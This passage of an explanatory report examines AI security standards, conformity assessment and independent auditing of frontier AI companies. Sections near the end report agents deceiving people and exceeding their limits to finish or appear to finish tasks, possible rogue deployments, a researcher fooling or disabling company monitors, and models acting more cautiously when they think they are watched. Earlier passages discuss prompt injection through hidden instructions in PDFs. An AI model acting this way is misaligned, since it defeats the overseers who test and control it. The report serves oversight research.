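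A neighbouring provision may widen the gap. ETSI tells system operators to choose controls by considering, among other things, their cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". A hospital with a high risk tolerance could therefore justify rather weak protections for patients' messages, even though the patients had no say in that tolerance.

An agreed scale would help. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels according to the attackers each should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. If a standards body assigned a level to each kind of model and data, the assessor would only have to check whether the hospital had the measures for the assigned level. People would still argue about the assignments, but they could do so once and in public, whereas now each assessor has to settle the matter privately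 for every client.

#### "Withstand" adversarial attacks

Developers and system operators must ensure that AI systems can "withstand" adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. No chatbot would meet this requirement if it were read literally. ETSI seems to accept this in the guide, which notes that organisations do not always prevent breaches and need to plan for them.

For a chatbot, the guide recommends analysing the likely threats and applying controls from a list of common weaknesses published by OWASP, a software security non-profit. The hospital should also tie each standard control to test cases. The guide also suggests testing for instructions hidden in uploaded PDFs and adding such attacks to the annual penetration test. An assessor who has read the guide has a much better idea of where to look than one who has read only the provision, but still doesn't know how skilled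 an attacker to assume, how long the attacker should keep trying, or how many attacks may succeed before the chatbot fails.

A version that two assessors could apply might have two parts:

- A skilled outside tester with an ordinary patient account and no inside knowledge works for 40 hours and does not manage to see or change another patient's booking.
- Of 500 test PDFs with hidden instructions, no more than 5 make the chatbot give advice that it should refuse to give.

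The number of test files matters as much as the pass mark. Suppose 0.6% of such files fool the chatbot, and the rule is that none may succeed. An assessor who tries 50 files has about a 74% chance of seeing no successes and passing the chatbot (0.994^50). One who tries 500 has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one and failing it. Two competent assessors can therefore reach different verdicts on the same chatbot because the rule doesn't specify how many files to test.

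A low failure rate can also be poor protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 of them has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The hospital might tolerate that if the worst result is a silly reply, but not if the attacker could change other people's bookings.

ETSI's guide occasionally comes close to a testable rule. System operators have to tell users before they update a model, and the guide suggests at least one month's notice, which is easy to check. For companies selling access to a model, it suggests a limit of "X requests per minute per user" but gives no value for X. Both are only examples, so a hospital that gave its patients a week's notice could still meet the standard.

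### The missing conformance specification

ETSI left checking to a separate document, TS 104 216, whose title describes it as a conformance assessment for EN 304 223. In the December 2025 standard, ETSI writes that this specification "provides guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems". But on 16 January 2026 the public-sector news service Wired-Gov described it as "currently in development", and it is unclear whether ETSI has published it since. ETSI's documents are free to download, so a hospital can quickly look for the specification before hiring an assessor.

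Two days before the Wired-Gov item, ETSI had announced the standard as a "mature" set of baseline requirements. The requirements may have been mature, since they had been through a public consultation and a vote, but the means of checking them were at a much earlier stage.

A supplier can claim to meet the standard while the guidance is unfinished, because ETSI lists TS 104 216 among documents that may be useful but are not necessary for conformance. An outside firm can write its own test plan and confirm the claim, but the supplier cannot give a good reason to think that a different firm would have confirmed it too.

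Without the specification, an assessor can still give a hospital useful findings. The assessor can confirm facts, such as that the published hash matched the file on 3 March, or that the live permissions matched the approved ones. The assessor can also report the result of a test under stated conditions, or certify that a product meets criteria the assessor has written down.

When an assessor writes "conforms" beside a provision that depends on a word like "proportionate" or "withstand", the verdict relies on a threshold that the assessor chose and the reader may never see. The hospital should therefore ask its supplier how the assessor interpreted each such word. If the assessor took "withstand" to mean surviving eight hours of attacks by someone without an account, the hospital can decide whether that is enough for a chatbot that any patient can use, and it may well decide that it isn't.

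When the specification is available, it needs to define the attacker, the effort and the number of tests. If it only turned each provision into a question, such as "Is the system designed to withstand attacks?", assessors would still disagree about the answers. Suppliers with earlier certificates might also need a new assessment, because their assessors had used private criteria.

### What is finished in America and Europe

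NIST has the opposite problem from ETSI. Its general catalogue of security controls and the procedures for assessing them are final, but its AI overlays are unfinished. An overlay is a set of controls selected from the catalogue and adapted to one kind of system, with guidance. The catalogue has more than 1,000 controls and enhancements, so a good selection would save the hospital and its assessor a lot of work.

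NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes five overlays, including separate ones for single agents and groups of agents. The chatbot belongs under the overlay for assistants based on language models, though its access to the booking software might also make it an agent.

The guidance for predictive AI is furthest along. NIST (2026) released an annotated outline in January for discussion at a workshop, and planned to include its content in two reports, NISTIR 8605 and 8605A. It asked for first comments by 13 February so it could consider them for an initial public draft. The project page had no such draft by late October. For developers, NIST (2025) said it would be useful to map the catalogue onto existing guidance for building AI, "resources pending", which suggests that the work depended on money or staff.

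An assessor in America can therefore use finished procedures to check the chatbot's passwords, permissions and logs. For prompt injection, the assessor has to decide which general controls are relevant, and another assessor may choose differently.

#### The presumption of conformity

In the European Union, an unfinished standard has legal consequences. The AI Act sets fairly general requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. European standards bodies then write technical standards at the European Commission's request. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes a harmonised standard, which has a special legal effect.

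If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. This "presumption of conformity" moves part of the burden of proof from the company to the authorities. It extends only to what the standard covers, so following a standard on management procedures would not create a presumption that a chatbot is secure against attack. Without a harmonised standard, the company can still comply, but it has to work out what "appropriate" means and defend its answer.

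The effect is even greater for some biometric systems, because a company may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards. Otherwise it must go to a notified body.

The standards are late. BSI (2026), the British standards body, reported in July that EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that the AI Act requires from providers of high-risk AI, had not been published or cited in the Official Journal. BSI also compared the Act with two existing management system standards, ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, and concluded that existing standards do not match the Act's obligations as written. For example, neither covers the compliance strategy that the Act requires. A supplier with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has some of the necessary procedures but not the presumption of conformity.

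Meeting ETSI's EN 304 223 does not give a supplier a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because it is not a harmonised standard under the Act. It is easily mistaken for one because it is a "European Standard".

The delay helped to push back the law's deadlines. Most obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. The obligations would apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as lifts. A chatbot that answers general questions and books appointments is probably not high-risk. A hospital in the EU would need legal advice if its chatbot began to decide how urgently patients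 need care.

The standards for the Cyber Resilience Act illustrate the normal route. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI launches approval process supporting Cyber Resilience Act* (August 2026) reported that ETSI had sent 17 final draft standards for particular kinds of product to 41 member organisations for comment. ETSI wants them to become harmonised standards. The drafts show that European bodies can write detailed security standards for a law, though even these still needed comments and approval.

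The presumption also gives considerable influence to the committees that write the standards. If a committee sets a lenient threshold, a company that meets it still gets the presumption, and an authority that thinks the system is unsafe has to prove it. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a European Ombudsman inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability when it adopts AI standards.

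#### Interim guides

Some governments have published their own guidance in the meantime. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, released 16 guides based on a pilot in which companies tried out the AI Act's requirements. The guides cover subjects such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and come with checklists.

A company can use the guides to find gaps in its records and to see how a regulator reads the law. They are not binding, and following them brings no presumption of conformity. An assessor in another country could also judge the same evidence differently. The guides are most useful as worked examples, roughly like those TR 104 128 gives for ETSI's standard. AESIA may have to revise them once the harmonised standards are published.

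| Source of the rules | What is final | What is unfinished or late | What an assessor can use now |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI | The standard and the guide with examples | The conformance specification, in development in January 2026 | The provisions, plus the assessor's own tests and thresholds |
| NIST | The general controls and the procedures for assessing them | All five AI overlays | Finished procedures for ordinary security, with the assessor's own choice of controls for AI |
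| EU AI Act | The law | EN 18286, unpublished in July 2026; most high-risk obligations, postponed to 2027 and 2028 | The text of the law and guides such as Spain's |

### The case against detailed tests

Some people would prefer that the guidance never become very detailed. Like supporters of safety cases, they worry that fixed tests go out of date, and that a test precise enough for two assessors to agree on may soon cover only old attacks. ETSI warns in the guide that its list of common threats will go out of date as new ones emerge. ETSI (2026) went further when it announced its specification for continuous auditing, calling audits at a single point in time "no longer sufficient" for changing AI systems.

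Detailed tests can also make security worse. Suppose the conformance specification included 200 prompt injections that a chatbot must resist. A supplier could get a perfect score by filtering only those 200, and both assessors would pass the product even if an injection not on the list worked every time. Cryptographic software has a related problem because validation under the FIPS 140 standard in the United States applies to a particular version. After a security patch, an agency may have to choose between the validated version and the patched one.

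Producing the records a test procedure requires also costs money. A large model company can pay people to do this, but a small supplier may spend most of its security budget on paperwork and have little left for the permission settings.

These are good arguments against putting a fixed list of attacks in a standard. They are weaker arguments against specifying the attacker, the effort and the failure rate, because those change more slowly. "A skilled tester with a patient account and 40 hours" will still make sense after today's prompt injections stop working, because the tester will try new ones. The 40 hours may need to fall or rise as AI tools make attackers faster, but revising one number is much easier than rewriting a list of attacks.

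Test organisers can keep the attack files secret and replace them often, which would defeat the supplier with 200 filters. But the hospital could not then repeat the test itself and would have to trust the organiser. It would also have to compare results carefully, because two suppliers tested six months apart may have faced attacks of quite different difficulty.

Vague wording also becomes outdated, but less visibly, because its interpretation can change without anyone having to announce it. A standard can keep the word "withstand" for twenty years while assessors gradually change what they take it to mean.

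### Principles Based Assurance

Britain's NCSC keeps the principles and asks for a structured argument to support them, an approach it calls Principles Based Assurance. It developed the approach to move away from schemes in which a laboratory checks a product against fixed criteria. In 2025 the NCSC announced a network of Cyber Resilience Test Facilities, where independent assessors would use the approach on connected products.

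The assessor breaks each principle down into claims about the product, and the developer supplies the evidence. This is the same Claims-Arguments-Evidence structure as a safety case, but the principles are set externally, so two suppliers have to address the same principles even if their products have little in common.

For the hospital, the principle might be that the system withstands attack. One claim under it would be that a patient using the chatbot cannot change another patient's booking. The argument could be that the booking software accepts changes only to the record of the logged-in patient, and that the chatbot cannot change which patient is logged in. The evidence would include the permission settings, the login design, and a report from testers who tried to bypass both.

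When a new kind of attack appears, the hospital can keep the principle and the claim and replace only the test report, which answers much of the worry about ageing. The approach also allows for unusual designs. A supplier whose chatbot cannot write to the booking system could support the claim in one sentence, but under a fixed procedure it might still have to run 500 tests.

However, Principles Based Assurance requires much more judgement from assessors than a fixed test, where they compare a result with a pass mark. They have to decide whether the claims cover the whole principle, whether the evidence is relevant, and whether there is enough of it for the particular use. An assessor of the chatbot has to know both how language models fail and how hospitals book appointments, and few people know both. The assessor is also reading an argument by someone who wants the product to pass, so the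 sceptics' warnings about confirmation bias apply too.

The approach only partly meets the definition at the start of this section. Two assessors may well reach different verdicts on the booking claim, but they can usually find out why. For example, both might accept the permission settings and the login design, while one thinks two days of testing was too short. The hospital can settle that by paying for three more days. If the assessors had only written "conforms" and "does not conform" beside the word "withstand", the hospital would not have known what to fix.

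An assessment can also combine fixed tests with judgement. Comparing two hashes doesn't require a structured argument. The claim about bookings could be checked against a fixed minimum, such as the 40 hours of testing, along with a judgement about whether the testers tried the right things. Deciding what is "proportionate" will probably require judgement for longest, because people disagree about the value of what the hospital is protecting.

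Whoever runs such a scheme can measure how much the judgement varies by having several assessors judge the same file of evidence separately and write down their reasons before comparing them. If they disagree because some missed a fault, the remedy is training. If they all saw the same faults and still disagree about whether the chatbot passes, more training will not help much, and somebody has to rewrite the claim.

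## Can outside checkers see enough and stay independent?

The hospital can give an assessor evidence about its own chatbot, but the evidence about the underlying model belongs to the model company. That company decides who may see the evidence, usually chooses who assesses it, and often pays them.

A useful outside check needs five things, and a company can easily provide some of them without the others:

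- access to the model, the records and the staff who understand them
- enough skill to make sense of all this
- independence in how the checker is chosen and paid
- freedom to publish the findings
- criteria to check against

### Access, independence and publication

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish what they found. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko's article in Scientific American, collects criticisms of the idea.

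Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor given a million documents gets no more done than one given none. In his view, auditors mainly need to talk to people. One conversation with the engineer who set up the contractors' traffic at Anthropic might have revealed that the biological weapons classifiers were off.

But auditors who spend months among the staff may come to like them. Chiodo imagines them going for drinks with the team on Fridays and then finding it hard to criticise friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A checker could reduce this risk by rotating its on-site auditors and having a colleague who has never met the staff write the verdict, though that colleague would know less.

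Amodei would let Anthropic redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not merely unfavourable findings. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves any right to redact has already failed on safety, and Edwards expects companies to redact for political and commercial reasons. Chiodo's position seems too strict, since the public doesn't benefit from an account of how to steal a model. Edwards's worry is harder to answer, because almost anything inside an AI company is arguably proprietary. It would help if the evaluator could always say how much the company had removed and whether the missing text affected the conclusion.

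Chiodo also wants an audit team to include every role on the development team, because auditors can't check the work of a role they lack. Few outside organisations could manage this for a large AI company. A smaller team can still do good work if it says which parts it was not qualified to judge.

A company that chooses its own assessor can get a misleading report even when every candidate is honest. Suppose the company's controls are weak, and any one assessor has a 30% chance of judging them adequate. If the company can consult four assessors privately and hire whichever seems most favourable, the chance that at least one would judge the controls adequate is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%, assuming they judge independently. The public would see only the favourable report. A board committee or regulator could prevent this by choosing the assessor, or by making the company disclose every assessor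 it approached.

### The auditors promised under the White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The company itself monitors its models' abilities and alignment, and keeps them from hacking into systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

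The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

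| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor model safety<br>Hire an external auditor<br>Announce a dated plan for putting technical safety controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls<br>Aim for an independent committee of the board to have met and reviewed compliance |

These pledges are also voluntary, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company that signs a contract on New Year's Eve keeps its promise even if the auditor doesn't start until the summer. The dated commitments don't include publishing the auditor's findings.

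The auditor's purpose is also unclear. In September the outsider's task was to assess whether controls were working. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor of controls might check whether a monitor read all the traffic it was supposed to, which is fairly ordinary audit work. Monitoring model safety requires judging what the model might do, and accounting firms have little experience of that.

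#### What an auditor can attest before the standards exist

The deadline for hiring the auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards. In that month the auditor could confirm facts, for instance that the internal team has eight members and that its head reports to the board. The auditor could also run and describe a test, perhaps having an agent try to reach the internet from a closed environment and timing how long the alarm takes. If the company has already published a safety framework, the auditor could compare the company's practice with it. But the auditor could not confirm that the controls met the minimum standards, because those standards might not exist yet.

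Even in February, the auditor could attest only that the controls looked well designed. It takes longer to establish whether they work reliably. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, a common kind of security audit, the auditor examines how controls worked over a period, often six months or more. A six-month period starting on 1 February 2027 would end on 31 July, and the company may well have replaced its best model by the time the auditor had written the report.

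The standards are also "internal", so each company can write its own. One company might require its monitors to read every action an agent takes, while another might require only a tenth, and both could get a clean report. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards and best practices, which could narrow the difference.

An auditor hired early can read the draft standard and warn the company that a word such as "appropriate" is impossible to test. But an auditor who then rewrites the standard would be judging their own work.

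### The audit firm's objection

Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, raises that conflict of interest in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). Desai argues that the accord calls for independent assessments without saying who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An assessor might also agree to examine only a small part of the system, and customers might take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole.

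Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it would gain customers if the accord required accreditation. That gives little reason to doubt Desai's description of the accord, which is short enough for anyone to check, but more reason to be careful about the proposed remedies. These include minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent quality review and, "where appropriate", accreditation.

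Disclosure and published methods would take little effort and help every reader. Accreditation is a harder choice because it favors established firms and could exclude small research groups that know more about how models misbehave. METR used its knowledge of AI research to find the faults in Anthropic's arguments, while the Nimrod's independent adviser was well qualified but failed to do the reading. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. A joint team would make sense, with one member checking whether the monitor ran and another checking whether a model could fool it.

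The American accountants' institute AICPA and the company AIUC already offer a SOC 2 examination together with a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai welcomes the combination but warns that a stronger method does not make the person applying it independent.

A California State Assembly analysis describes a bill under which almost anyone, from an individual to a university or company, could be an "AI auditor" by carrying out certain audits for someone else. Schellman and METR could both fit that definition, so other rules would have to address auditors' skill and conflicts of interest.

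### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It concerns catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles these risks. The framework must explain the developer's approach to matters such as setting danger thresholds, applying safeguards and using third parties to assess risks, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and post an update within 30 days of a material change, according to the National Law Review. Before deploying a new frontier model, a developer must also publish a transparency report. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* says this report includes a summary of the risk assessments and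 the role of any outside evaluators. The same paper says the developer may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but not to hire them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only makes developers say "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Earlier proposals went further. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required third-party audits of developers' safety measures before release, according to a July 2025 Assembly analysis. In July 2025, the draft of SB 53 still required yearly third-party audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

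California's Office of Emergency Services receives information that the public does not. Large developers send it confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but a California Legislature analysis says the report will be anonymised and aggregated. A hospital could learn from the report that incidents had doubled, but probably not whether its own supplier was responsible.

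*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026 (Ziosi and colleagues), is largely favorable to this approach. It says the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The reasoning is that early rules could entrench bad policies, so the state should collect evidence first.

The trust part of this is much more developed than the verification part. An official can ask a sharp question about a summary but can't tell from it alone whether the tests took place. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without robust third-party verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Ziosi and colleagues also think California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment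 ecosystem, and they don't expect SB 53 to settle the matter.

Employees may be the best verifiers. SB 53 protects staff who report safety risks or violations, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer at the company is far better placed than a California official to notice that a published framework is false, but this helps only if the engineer trusts the protection enough to report it.

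The Carnegie report illustrates how small the field is. One of its 13 writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers is now at OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, which came after the work, and they are not evidence of bias. A rule barring anyone with ties to an AI company from checking such companies would exclude many of the people able to do it.

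### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it helps companies show that they meet binding obligations in the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for the most capable models. A company that signs it writes a framework for managing severe risks, and then a report on each model that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. It sends both to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and the public may get only a summary.

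The code is stricter than SB 53 about outside evaluation. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or they searched early and could not find anyone suitable. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it means the shortage weakens the testing requirement. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

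| | White House accord | SB 53 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company writes | Internal standards for its controls | A framework, transparency reports, risk summaries and incident reports | A framework, model reports and incident reports |
| Who reads it | The board committee and the auditors | The public reads the framework and transparency reports; the state reads the rest | The AI Office; the public may see summaries |
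| Who can verify it | An external auditor or evaluator whom the company hires | State officials and employees, with no compulsory outside audit | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions, and the Commission |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves both California and Europe. In it, OpenAI promises to record why a model's risks are acceptable, including the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold", which are much like the defeaters in a safety case. OpenAI will reassess the framework at least once a year and decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

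OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators. The European code could still require it to use them for a particular model, but a reader of the framework can't tell which models outsiders will test or what they will see. OpenAI is firmer about ordinary security, listing SOC 2 Type II audits, ISO 27001 certification and penetration tests. These may be easier to promise because they are established services with established criteria.

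### METR's own assessment of four companies

METR started from Anthropic's argument when it reviewed the company's reports. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR wrote its own argument about Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That argument addressed "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to selected non-public information, such as how their staff used those models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) divides the work into three questions: whether the agents could do harm, whether they would try, and whether safeguards would stop them.

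METR tested the agents' capabilities with six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. The agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. They were significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

METR studied agents' motives by collecting incidents from public reports, the companies and its own tests. It rated each incident on how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and what the agent did to avoid detection. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power.

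A METR researcher had the most unusual access, in a test of safeguards. The researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking its monitors while playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Models at the time had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

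METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. One incident is a weak test, but METR's forecast was better than OpenAI's assumption that its agents would stay isolated.

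The report's main limitation is that METR could not verify everything the companies told it. METR's confidence in monitoring rests partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the models' written reasoning to look legible. If a company was mistaken, its model's reasoning would be a less reliable guide to what the model was doing. The test run from inside a company covered only that company's monitors, and METR found that monitors varied in quality. The findings describe February and March, and the models have changed since.

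METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one summarising findings across all four, according to its lawyers, Neal & Leroy. A hospital choosing a supplier would particularly like to know whose monitors were weakest, but keeping the company reports private probably made it easier to persuade four competitors to take part.

Donors fund METR, so it depends less on AI companies' money than a commercial auditor does. But it still needs the companies' cooperation, because they give it model access and free use of the models, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that disliked a finding could decline to take part next time. A legal right of access would protect METR from that better than any rule about fees.

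### Secrecy about stolen weights

Companies have good reason to keep some details of their defences secret, because a detailed public account would help a thief steal a model's weights and run the model without the company's safeguards. But outsiders cannot judge defences they know nothing about.

A short appendix in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covers the security of model weights. It lists six kinds of attack, including compromised suppliers and physical break-ins, and ten notable controls. The table shows four of these controls and what a reader would need to know to judge each one.

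| Control | What Anthropic says | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slower transfers make it harder to copy multi-terabyte weights unnoticed | The speed limit, and how soon an alarm sounds |
| Approval by a second person | Another employee must approve requests for access to the weights | The part that Anthropic redacted, and how often approvers refuse |
| Approved software only | Employees' devices run only pre-approved programs | How a program gets approved |
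| Short sessions | Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | Whether any accounts are exempt |

The missing numbers can matter a great deal, because Anthropic's description is equally true whether data can leave at 1 gigabit per second or 10 megabits per second. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, a thief could copy them at the faster rate in about four and a half hours, perhaps overnight when nobody was watching. At the slower rate, it would take more than 18 days.

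Anthropic also redacted the entire appendix before this one, citing public safety. A reader can confirm almost nothing from the published text about whether the controls work. Anthropic says only that it has "attempted to broadly align" its programme with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. A customer could ask for the certificates and check their scope.

The most informative part describes the attackers Anthropic does not claim to stop, including nation states with new kinds of attack and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. That could include many ordinary engineers. Readers can't check how strong the defences are, but they can see that Anthropic does not claim they would stop a determined employee with the right permissions.

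These concerns don't justify keeping the details from an auditor who can protect them. The auditor could then publish a result that gives little help to a thief. For example, it might report that an outside team with an ordinary employee's laptop spent 200 hours trying to copy a dummy file the size of the model, and that security staff stopped the team after it had copied 3% of the file. The public would still have to trust the auditor, but would learn much more than it could from a list of ten controls.

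### Confirming which system was tested

An honest and thorough evaluation is of little use to the hospital if the company tested one model and serves another. The hospital can't check this by hashing the weights itself, because it only rents the model, but existing technology offers a way around this.

Before the evaluation, the company would compute a hash of the weights, the standing instructions and the safeguard settings, and give it to a third party. The evaluator would run the tests on a computer whose chip can sign a statement of exactly which files it has loaded, a technique called remote attestation. The results would be published with the hash. The computers that serve the hospital would produce the same kind of signed statement, and the hospital's software could compare the two. If they differed, the hospital would know that the test results might no longer apply.

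The company would not have to reveal its weights, because nobody can reconstruct them from a hash. Short instructions are easier to guess, so the company would add a long random string to them before hashing.

This would deal with unannounced updates, but everyone has to trust the chip's maker. Safeguards also often run on separate computers, which would need their own attestation, and a company could leave out some of its traffic. At Anthropic, the contractors' traffic used the same models as everyone else's, so a hash of the weights alone would have matched while the classifiers were off.

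Even identical model files can behave differently for different people. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but told them they were talking to different people. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average. However, the models' answers tended to be more cautious, and their reasoning longer and more critical, when they were told they were talking to AI company employees. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones don't, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

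Evaluators who identify themselves may therefore see better behaviour than a patient would. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed, which they could do through ordinary customer accounts. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of everyday use don't let anyone anticipate new problems. Evaluators could also run planned tests through ordinary accounts, but the tests might reveal who is running them. Steinhardt says the field does not yet know how to solve this.
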